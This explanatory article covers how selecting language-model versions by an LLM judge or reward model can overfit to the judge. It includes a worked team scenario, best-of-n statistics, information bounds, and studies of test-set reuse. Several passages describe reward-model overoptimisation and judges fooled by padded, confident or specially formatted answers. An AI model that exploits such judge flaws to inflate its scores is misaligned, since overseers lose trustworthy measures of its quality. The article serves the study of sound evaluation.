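# When an evaluation score is used to choose the model: selection, overfitting to the judge, and safeguards

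## How an evaluation score comes to shape the model it measures

Developers of language models usually produce many versions, test them and keep one. A short program can grade tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. Advice, summaries and conversation have no answer key, and human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model grade the responses. Once developers use these grades to choose which version to keep, the grades influence what the chosen model is like as well as measuring it, even though no version was trained to earn high grades.

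### Judges and reward models

A judge is whatever scores the quality of a model's outputs. It is sometimes a crowd of human voters, but more often a reward model or a large language model (LLM) with grading instructions.

An LLM judge receives a question, an answer and a description of what to look for, and writes a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes verdicts that score an answer and verdicts that pick the best answer from a set. The format affects how often answers tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and roughly two thirds of the pairs of competing answers tied. On a matched set of pairs, asking which answer was better cut the ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Another remedy is to use the judge's probabilities instead of its final score.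 *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the average score, Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to each possible score x. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields 7.4.

A reward model gets to a number by a different route. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and fit one that outputs a single number. They then train it on human comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, asked paid labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Training set the scores so that the gap between two answers expresses the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other:

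P(labeler prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a reward model scores two responses equally, a labeler is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If one response leads by a point, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers it is about 73%. In a cross-validation test, such reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

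### What the scores choose between

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. One run can produce dozens. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to handle long documents, evaluates 60 checkpoints, one every two steps of a 120-step run, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. The choice seems likely to matter, because *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points of accuracy between the best and worst checkpoints of the same run, across 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematics.

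A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose and that isn't learned during training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the number of passes through the data. The data mix is the proportion of the training data that comes from each source. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to instruct the model. Rewriting it changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. A candidate is any version considered for selection, whichever of these makes it different from the others.

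### A month of choosing by score

A hypothetical team of six is building a customer-support assistant on top of an open model. The team has 400 test questions and an LLM judge that grades each reply from 1 to 10. A candidate model's score is its average grade over the 400 questions.

In the first week, the team does one training run on each of four data mixes and saves ten checkpoints per run. The judge scores all forty checkpoints. The team uses the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run to represent that run (decision 1), then keeps the mix whose best checkpoint scored highest, at 7.2 against 7.0 for the runner-up (decision 2).

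The team spends the second week on the learning rate. Of five runs on the winning mix, two score poorly over their first three checkpoints, so the team stops them to save computing time (decision 3). The other three runs produce thirty checkpoints, and the team uses the best one as the starting point for all later work (decision 4).

In the third week, an engineer reads the lowest-graded replies, notices that curt ones do badly, and writes 2,000 new training examples that resemble the highest-graded ones (decision 5). The team does two more training runs on those examples and keeps the best of the twenty resulting checkpoints (decision 6). In the last week, the team writes twelve system prompts and keeps the best (decision 7). The result outscores the assistant that customers are using, so the team releases it (decision 8).

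By then the judge has scored 108 candidates and 43,200 replies. Its scores were never used to calculate the weight updates, but they determined every choice that led to the released model. The engineer also manually introduced the judge's preferences into the training data by adding 2,000 examples.

Teams can reasonably use evaluation scores to guide their work. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tests that agents struggle with at first, because these give teams "a hill to climb". It also warns that "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization". If every test item calls for a search, for example, an agent loses no points for searching needlessly.

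*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in statistical terms. When a team reuses a test item while tuning, the item becomes part of the search that produces the winner as well as a way to measure it. The winner's score on those items then shows which candidate happened to look best, but the team needs to know how well its choice would do on new data, on average, if it ran the same tuning procedure again. The two results coincide when there has been no search, but differ in an adaptive search, where the team uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, as happened in all four weeks above.

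### Selecting by a score and training on it

The alternative is to train on the judge's score directly. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge grades each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-graded ones more probable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* did this with about 117,000 prompts and eight sampled answers per prompt, so one pass would take about 940,000 gradings. The judges ran on as many machines as the model being trained.

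The imagined team has 43,200 gradings, fewer than the 256,000 graded answers used to train InstructGPT, and it gets much less out of each. It reduces them to 108 averages and uses most of those only to find the largest. Training uses its gradings to compute a gradient, a direction in which to move every weight. Selection has no gradient, so it depends on people, or on the ordinary drift of a training run, to produce something the judge will score highly, and it can return only a candidate that already exists. Training isn't limited to existing candidates, which is why Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. However, an engineer can look at a few dozen grades, work out what the judge rewards, and supply more of it in one go, which a gradient cannot do.

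Both methods keep the versions that the judge prefers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) shows the effect of such selection without any change to the weights. A frozen model wrote between 4 and 40 answers to each question, a judge picked one, and a separate model graded the pick. On average, the picks scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge had 4 to choose from and 17.2 points higher when it had 40, while the average quality of the whole pool hardly changed. The judge was choosing among answers rather than models, and the grader belonged to the same model family as one of the two judges, so the two may have shared some preferences. Still, this is decent evidence that selection alone can change results substantially, in this case for the better. The size of the change depends on the number of candidates and how much they differ.

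A judge can also be too weak to help much. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. When it chose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, and agreement of that kind doesn't help in choosing among them.

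Some projects use the same judge both to train a model and to choose among its checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand what speakers imply, uses a judge's verdict as the training reward, saves a checkpoint at every step, and picks the one that the same judge scores highest on 100 held-out examples per category. The held-out examples guard against picking a checkpoint that has merely memorised its training questions, but not against a flaw in the judge, which would affect both training and selection. The project's final results come from outside benchmarks that were used for neither. Some alignment researchers hold that selecting on held-back tests differs from training on them in kind, not just in strength.

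### An early instance: InstructGPT

Developers have used learned judges to select models since the first modern chat models. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labelers before doing any reinforcement learning. Developers usually decide when to stop such training by tracking validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts written answers it has not trained on. When this loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning the particulars of its training examples.

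The supervised models overfit on validation loss after one pass through the data. The team trained for sixteen passes anyway because, it reported, longer training raised both the reward model's score and human preference ratings "despite this overfitting". The search covered the number of passes and five or seven learning rates, depending on the size of the model. The team made its final selection by the reward model's score on validation prompts, which, according to the paper's appendix, had proved "more predictive of human preference results compared to validation loss".

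The researchers used the same score for other choices in the project. To get the best out of plain GPT-3 for a comparison, two of them each spent an hour looking for a good opening text, and they used the one with the highest reward-model score. They also used the score to choose checkpoints of two rival models, trained on the public datasets FLAN and T0. The supervised model chosen by this score became the baseline in the human comparisons. It was apparently not the starting point for InstructGPT itself, since the appendix describes separate models for that purpose, with two passes of fine-tuning and learning rates chosen by validation loss. The reward model's preferences therefore seem not to have influenced InstructGPT twice, through the choice of its starting model and again through training.

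This precedent supports choosing by a judge, but the reward model was trained on the preferences of labelers who also supplied many of the ratings that confirmed it, so some agreement was to be expected. Later evidence supports the complaint about validation loss. In the study by Chang and colleagues, choosing a checkpoint by that loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did better than choosing by loss, but it remained unclear whether it did better than keeping the last checkpoint. The estimated gain over the last checkpoint on the mathematical runs was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

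### Taste and sampling noise

A spread of 3.5 points between checkpoints and a gain of about nothing from choosing among them look hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation is that a score has several ingredients. For a candidate c and a set of test items I:

score(c, I) = quality(c) + taste(c) + noise(c, I)

Sampling noise is the part of a score that depends on which items happened to be in the test. A model can score well because the test happens to include items it handles well, and then do worse on a different set. Chang and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their test items in half at random, choosing the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and comparing it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other. The scorer only checked whether the answers were correct, so a judge's preferences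 cannot explain the drop.

Taste is the part of a score that reflects the judge's systematic preferences rather than quality. A village baking judge with a sweet tooth will pick the sweetest cake every year, even when the bakers and recipes are new. LLM judges also have well-documented tastes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it examined favoured whichever answer came first. Answers padded with repetitive lists could fool all of them, though GPT-4 was fooled much less often than the others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also describes a preference for confident phrasing, where "definitely X" can outscore "likely X" even when the cautious answer is more accurate.

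The imagined team kept its data mix because of a 0.2-point lead. Suppose it writes 400 new questions and uses them to score the two leading checkpoints again. If the lead disappears, it was probably sampling noise. If the lead holds, the winning mix may give customers better answers, or it may give longer and more confident ones that this judge will overrate on any set of questions. If the judge is overrating them, the team has overfitted to the judge, and testing on more new questions won't reveal it. Choosing by score favors lucky sampling, better answers and answers the judge overrates, and a team that does it usually gets some of each.

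## How much pressure choosing the best of many applies

How much of each a team gets depends on how many candidates it compares, and on how widely quality, taste and sampling noise vary among them. A simple model makes this exact. Suppose every candidate's quality, taste and noise are independent draws from three normal (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviations σ_q, σ_t and σ_e. A standard deviation measures how far a typical draw lies from the average. Its square, the variance, adds up across independent parts, so the scores have standard deviation

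σ_s = √(σ_q² + σ_t² + σ_e²)

### Dividing the winner's lead

Let m(n) be the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. The best of n candidates therefore scores, on average, m(n)·σ_s above the mean candidate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how such a lead divides when a score is the true reward plus independent noise. Each part gets a share proportional to its variance. The same rule holds for three parts:

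gain in quality = m(n)·σ_s × σ_q²/σ_s² = m(n)·σ_q²/σ_s

The formulas for the gains in taste and noise replace σ_q² with σ_t² and σ_e², respectively. Each part contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance, so a part with twice the standard deviation of another contributes four times as much.

For example, a judge might score candidates out of 100, with standard deviations of 2 points for quality, 2 for taste and 1 for noise. The variances are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9, so the scores have a standard deviation of 3.

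| Part of the score | Standard deviation | Rise from best of 27 | Rise from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| Taste | 2 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Whole score | 3 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

If the team scores the best of 27 again on fresh items, that model's lead falls from 6.0 points to 5.33 on average. Only 2.67 points of the lead are quality, so the original score overstated the improvement by 3.33 points. The small drop on fresh items doesn't show that the lead is mostly real, because rescoring removes only a fifth of the overstatement.

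A bigger test doesn't help much here either. With enough items to eliminate noise, quality and taste would each rise by 2.83 points instead of 2.67, because removing noise strengthens selection for everything the judge likes. Halving the spread of taste would help more, raising quality by 3.27 points and taste by only 0.82. This is a reason to use a better judge or add a second one with different tastes.

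Two of the assumptions often fail in ways that are easy to correct for. The first is that candidates are independent. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, and if every pair of candidates' scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Forty checkpoints from four runs apply less pressure than forty separate models would. The second assumption is that the judge's taste is unrelated to quality. If the judge likes long answers and customers dislike them, taste and quality are negatively correlated, and a strong enough negative correlation makes the best-scoring candidate worse than a random one. In this model, that can happen only if taste varies more than quality.

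Zhang and colleagues measured the part due to noise. They searched for good prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using random search and DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically. The questions have answer keys, so a judge's taste did not affect the scores. They compared the best prompt's observed score with a reference value that weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, and so is close to the expected score of a random pick. When they chose the prompt on one half of the items and scored it on the other half, instead of using all the items for both, its lead over the reference value fell from 3.06 to 2.25 points for random search on mathematics, from 1.90 to 1.17 for random search on law, from 1.43 to 0.67 for DSPy on mathematics, and from 1.01 to 0.08 for DSPy on law. The share of the lead that survived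 therefore ranged from about three quarters to less than a tenth. The comparison slightly overstates the noise, because choosing on half the items is less reliable than choosing on all of them.

### What a judge's accuracy is worth

In this model the correlation between score and quality is r = σ_q/σ_s, so the formula for quality can also be written as

gain in quality = m(n)·σ_q·r

Selecting with a perfect judge (r = 1) would gain m(n)·σ_q, which is 4.0 points in the example. The example's judge has a correlation of 0.67, so selecting with it gains 67% of that. In general, selection achieves a fraction r of the available improvement, regardless of the number of candidates.

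By this rule, a judge with a correlation of 0.47 should capture 47% of the available gain, but Landesberg found that it captured 21% in the March 2026 study of best-of-four selection described earlier. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models' answers, and three of the four answers to each prompt came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the discrepancy arises because the 0.47 correlation includes differences between prompts, which don't help to rank the answers to any one prompt. These differences made up about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels.

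Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The correlation between those differences was 0.27. The rule then predicts that the judge will capture 27% of the available gain, which is much closer to 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

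| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of available gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, the correlation within a prompt predicts the share captured to within six percentage points. The correlation across all answers overestimates the share every time, by up to 23 points. The simple model works surprisingly well for these five judges, though they are a small sample.

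A judge's correlation also depends on the candidates it compares. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share captured rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. The correlation falls late in a project, when the weak candidates are gone, so a judge that was useful for rejecting bad data mixes may be nearly useless for choosing among good checkpoints. If the spread of quality in the worked example shrinks from 2 points to 0.5 while taste and noise stay the same, the best of 27 gains only 0.22 points of quality but 3.5 points of taste.

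Landesberg qualifies the argument by saying that agreement across the dataset may be the right thing to measure when comparing whole models over many prompts. A team that chooses a checkpoint by its average score over 400 questions is making that kind of comparison. Averaging removes much of the error that varies from question to question, so a judge that ranks single answers badly can still rank models well. It doesn't remove a bias that affects every question, and Landesberg names judge bias as the main risk in comparing models. Agreement about which questions are hard also doesn't help to compare candidates that all answer the same questions. The most relevant check would be to compare the judge's average scores for several models, including some that are close in quality, with human assessments of those models.

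### Pressure in nats

The gain in points depends on the judge's scale and on how much the candidates vary. Researchers also measure selection with a quantity that depends on neither, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. When calculated with natural logarithms, it is expressed in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

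To apply it to a choice among candidates, rank all the candidates that a team's process could produce from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best score). A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the ranks of winners:

divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n

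The last step follows because the average of ln u for a winner is −1/n. The divergence is 2.33 nats for 27 candidates and 3.61 for 100. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates, and Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so choosing the better of any number of samples can't move the distribution by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as samples are added. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, which is a fair assumption for checkpoints but less so for a handful of standard settings. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In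 Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit differently, along with limits for other measures of divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n candidates outscores a fresh random draw with probability at most n/(n + 1), when the judge that chose it scores both. For 27 candidates, that limit is about 96%.

### The information bound on selection bias

The divergence shows how selective a choice was, but not how much of the winner's score was luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on that luck which holds for any method of choosing:

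expected overstatement ≤ σ√(2I)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one candidate's score. The theorem covers normal noise and any other noise whose extremes are no more likely than a normal distribution's. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the team's choice and the scores it observed. It measures how much the choice would change if the team chose again using new test items. A team that decides in advance to keep the last checkpoint has I = 0 and no selection bias. A team that picks the top score among n candidates of equal merit has I = ln n, because the winner depends only on which items were drawn. For 27 such candidates and a noise of 1 point, the bound is 2.57 points and the actual overstatement is about 2.0.

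The worked example has the same number of candidates and the same noise, but the overstatement is only 0.67 because its candidates actually differ in quality and taste, so new items would often produce the same winner. Russo and Zou showed this effect in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better than the rest. As they widened its lead from one to four standard deviations, both the information used and the bias shrank.

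Russo and Zou count as signal whatever would reappear in a new dataset. A judge's taste would reappear, so their bound treats it as signal and doesn't cover the error it causes. A judge with a strong and consistent taste can even make the measured selection bias smaller, because it favors the same candidate every time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a closely related inequality to put an upper limit on the improvement itself. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a choice that diverges by K nats from a random one can gain at most σ√(2K). With K = 2.33 and the example's σ of 3, the limit is 6.5 points, close to the actual rise of 6.0. They also found that when the judge is a reward model trained on M human comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller, so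 selecting harder than the data supports brings no further improvement.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human and much smaller reward models trained on its preferences. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They concluded that optimising against a reward model behaves much like picking among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. This gives some support to the model used here, although their experiments concerned answers to a prompt rather than whole models.

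### Why these nats don't compare with those of reinforcement learning

The 2.33 nats from choosing a checkpoint are not comparable to the KL divergences reported in reinforcement learning papers, because the two are measured over different things. If training moved a model by 30 nats, that would not show that selection was a minor influence. The divergence in reinforcement learning is over responses, and measures how much more probable the trained model makes its own answers than the starting model did. The 2.33 nats are over candidates, and measure how unusual the chosen candidate is among those the team might have produced.

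The KL divergence over candidates and the amount the responses change do not determine each other. Choosing the best of 27 checkpoints that give almost identical answers produces a divergence of 2.33 nats over candidates but barely changes the responses. Choosing between two system prompts, one of which makes the assistant reply in French, produces a divergence of at most 0.69 nats but can change every word that customers read.

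Comparing the KL divergence from training with that from selection is unreliable even when both are measured over responses. Gao and colleagues optimised against the same reward models by reinforcement learning and by sampling n answers and keeping the best (best-of-n). Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grew with the logarithm of n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports the same difference. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising the score, while a small change that targets the reward can raise the score with little divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the results against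 the reward model's own score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. For a team that both trains and selects, the rise in the judge's score is probably the better common measure, though it too is imperfect.

### What adaptive search adds

So far the team has made one choice from one batch, as developers do when they submit several private variants to Chatbot Arena and publish the best. Most projects then build new candidates from the winner and choose again, which can apply far more pressure for the same number of evaluations.

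Suppose a team can run 50 evaluations. If it uses them all on one batch and keeps the best candidate, the winner is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. It could instead make five variants, keep the best, make five variants of that one, and continue for ten rounds. The best of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above its batch's mean. If each round's variants inherit the last winner's full gain, and each round brings as much new heritable variation as the first, the gains add up to as much as 11.6 standard deviations. The team would need about 10^30 candidates to expect that gain from a single batch.

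Quality and taste are both heritable in this sense because they belong to the model. Luck with a particular set of items is not heritable if the team uses fresh items in each round. With the standard deviations of the worked example, the single batch of 50 gains 3.0 points of quality, 3.0 of taste and 0.75 of noise. Ten rounds of five gain 15.5 points of quality and 15.5 of taste, while the final score contains only 0.39 points of noise, from the last round. A check on new items would lower the lead only from 31.4 points to 31.0, although just half of the remaining lead is quality.

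Noise can also accumulate if the team reuses the same items. When a search tries many small changes and combines all those that seemed to help, each one can add a little luck to the score. Russo and Zou show that the information used in successive steps adds up, and that in the worst case the error after k adaptive queries grows in proportion to √k, compared with √(2 ln k) when the team picks the best of k. For the 108 evaluations in the imagined support team's month, those factors are 10.4 and 3.1. The comparison is rough because the worst case involves an unknown constant and real teams are not trying to overfit.

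Real searches are unlikely to approach the upper limit of 11.6, which assumes that improvements never run out or interfere with one another and that the judge's scale has no top. If the variation shrinks by 10% each round, the total falls to 7.6 standard deviations. If it halves each round, the total falls to 2.3, barely more than the single batch achieves.

A more worrying possibility is that taste can keep rising after quality has little room left to improve. There is a limit to how correct an assistant can be about a refund policy, but it may be able to keep getting warmer and more confident for a long time. If the new variation in quality halves every round while taste and noise keep their original spread, the winner after ten rounds has gained about 2.2 points of quality and 20 points of taste. Nearly all the quality gain comes in the first two rounds, yet the judge's score rises at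 about the same rate in all ten.

### When errors are not normal

Even in that case quality never fell. This is a general feature of the model as long as the parts are independent and normal: more selection may be wasteful, but on average it doesn't make the winner worse. Gao and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way. They used a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences, and chose among more and more answers by the smaller models' scores. The true reward of the chosen answers rose at first and then declined. They fitted it with the formula

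true reward = d(α − β·d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, and the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Independent normal noise can't produce a decline after that peak, so the researchers concluded that the errors must follow some other distribution or that another form of Goodhart's law was at work. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

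Heavy-tailed errors are one possible explanation. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. A judge's errors could plausibly be like this, since a particular phrase or format may trigger a greatly inflated grade. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of triggering such a flaw and gaining 30 extra points, with everything else as in the worked example. With 27 candidates, probably none will trigger it, and the expected gain in quality is about 2.1 points, a little less than the original 2.67. With 200, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A candidate that does will win whatever its quality, so the expected gain drops to about 1.1 points, compared with 3.7 for a judge without the flaw.

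Heavier tails also weaken the guarantee about sampling noise. Russo and Zou proved a second bound, for noise with moderately heavy tails, that grows in proportion to I instead of its square root. Going from 27 candidates to 729 doubles ln n, which raises the possible overstatement by 41% under the square-root bound. Under the heavier-tailed bound, the part that depends on the search doubles.

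## Tuning 36,000 classifiers on the test set

Machine learning researchers traditionally fit a model to a training set, use a separate validation set for choices such as the learning rate, and save a test set to measure the result. If they make those choices on the test set instead, the chosen model's reported score includes some luck. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did this deliberately in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* to see how much damage it does. Their experiments at Delft University of Technology are probably the strongest evidence that choosing by a reused score does little harm.

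Researchers already commonly choose models using the same data on which they report accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs whose organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers report accuracy on the validation set instead. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on that same set.

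### The experiment

The Delft researchers used five benchmarks. MNIST-1D consists of short signals modelled on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories. The other three are language tasks from the GLUE collection: MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). On each benchmark, the researchers did 30 runs with each of eight network architectures.

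Every run started with a new random split of the data, with validation and test sets of equal size. The researchers drew 30 configurations at random, each with its own learning rate, random seed and other settings, and trained a model on each. From these 30 models they picked one winner by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two:

gap = test accuracy of the test-picked model − test accuracy of the validation-picked model

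The gap can't be negative, because the model picked on the test set has the highest test accuracy of the 30. With eight architectures, 30 runs and 30 configurations, each benchmark required 7,200 models, for a total of 36,000 across the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Test items per run (approx.) | Runs with no gap | Mean gap, lowest to highest architecture (points) | Architectures with mean gap below run-to-run variation |
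|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 0.72 to 1.56 | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 8 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 0.99 to 1.58 | 4 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.26 to 2.81 | 7 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.20 to 0.85 | 8 of 8 |

When there was no gap, the two rules had nearly always chosen the same configuration. They did so in 98% of the ties on MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and in 90% on MRPC.

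Fregonara and colleagues counted the advantage of test-tuning as statistically significant once the 95% confidence interval for its win rate, with ties counting as half a win, lay entirely above 50%. That took about 3 configurations on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, and about 13 on CIFAR-10. This standard is easy to meet because test-tuning can tie but never lose, so a gap of any size in about four of the 30 runs is enough.

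On the three main benchmarks (MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC), the mean gap in test accuracy between the test-picked and validation-picked models was smaller than the run-to-run variation for 20 of the 24 pairs of architecture and benchmark. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the validation-picked model's test accuracy over the 30 runs. This comparison makes test-tuning look slightly less harmful than it is, because test-tuning only raises scores, whereas ordinary variation can also lower them.

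When all eight architectures were treated the same way, switching rules barely changed their ranking and never changed which came first. The ranking was identical under both rules on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring architectures swapped places, but in each case the two were too close to tell apart.

That result depends on everyone tuning the same way. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa scored 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 87.1% and taken first place. The runner-up could have overtaken the winner in the same way on MNIST-1D and RTE. The researchers acknowledge that such mixed comparisons favour the test-tuned model, and they encourage authors to report test-tuning openly.

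### An inflated score, but not a worse model

The validation and test sets were random halves of the same held-out data, so neither was a better guide to a model's true accuracy. The two rules therefore choose equally good models on average, and the mean gap measures only the winner's curse.

To check this on new images, the researchers rescored their CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs. The models picked on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those picked on the test set averaged 86.12%, so the small advantage of tuning on the test set had disappeared. Developers who tuned on the test set would have published a slightly inflated score but ended up with an equally good model.

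The inflation was also smaller than the best-of-n formula predicts. If all 30 models in a run were equally accurate and made their errors independently, the expected gap would be about 3.7 points on MNIST-1D, 2.7 on MRPC and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. The actual averages were about 1.1, 1.3 and 0.12. One reason is that the configurations differed in real quality. A model trained with a bad learning rate does poorly on whichever half of the data it is tested on, so only a few good configurations had a chance of being selected.

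The researchers also repeated the MNIST-1D experiment for one architecture with 100 configurations instead of 30. The two rules tied in 53% of runs, compared with 57% before. This small change is less reassuring than it seems because the validation and test sets also grew to 10,000 examples each, which reduces noise and could have hidden the effect of a longer search.

To find an upper limit, the team trained models directly on the test data, and the best of them reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy. Choosing models by their test scores achieved at most 9.6% of the improvement possible from training on the test data, and at most 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Memorising the test is an extreme form of training on a score, but the comparison shows that 30 random choices can exploit only a little of a test set's content.

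### Years of reuse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The Delft figures each cover a single search, whereas thousands of researchers have tuned their models on the best-known benchmarks for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the accumulated effect of this tuning. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested models from a decade of research on them.

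Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the leading model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the more accurate models lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old test items, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning.

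Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder. They could move average ImageNet accuracy by about 14 points by changing the share of human workers who had to agree that an image belonged to its category. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a bias in how they had matched the new images to the old, which relied on estimates of how often workers accepted each image. The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, since reuse could have inflated all the models' old scores by a similar amount.

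Machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle provide a broader test. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, while the final ranking depends on another part that the organisers use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), calls these findings a deep surprise, given how many teams reuse the same data.

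### Similar models make similar errors

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offered similarity between models as an explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If the models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%.

Similarity helps because luck that benefits all the candidates equally can't change which one wins. Only the items on which two models differ can separate them. If two equally accurate models agree in this sense on a fraction η of n test items, the difference between their scores has standard deviation

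√((1 − η)/n)

On a test of 400 items, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 3.1 points if the models agree on 62% of items, but 1.9 points if they agree on 85%. Candidates from a single search can be even more alike. Mania and colleagues took 20 random designs from an automated search for CIFAR-10 networks, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Pairs of these networks agreed on 97.5% of images, whereas they would have agreed on about 94% if their errors were independent.

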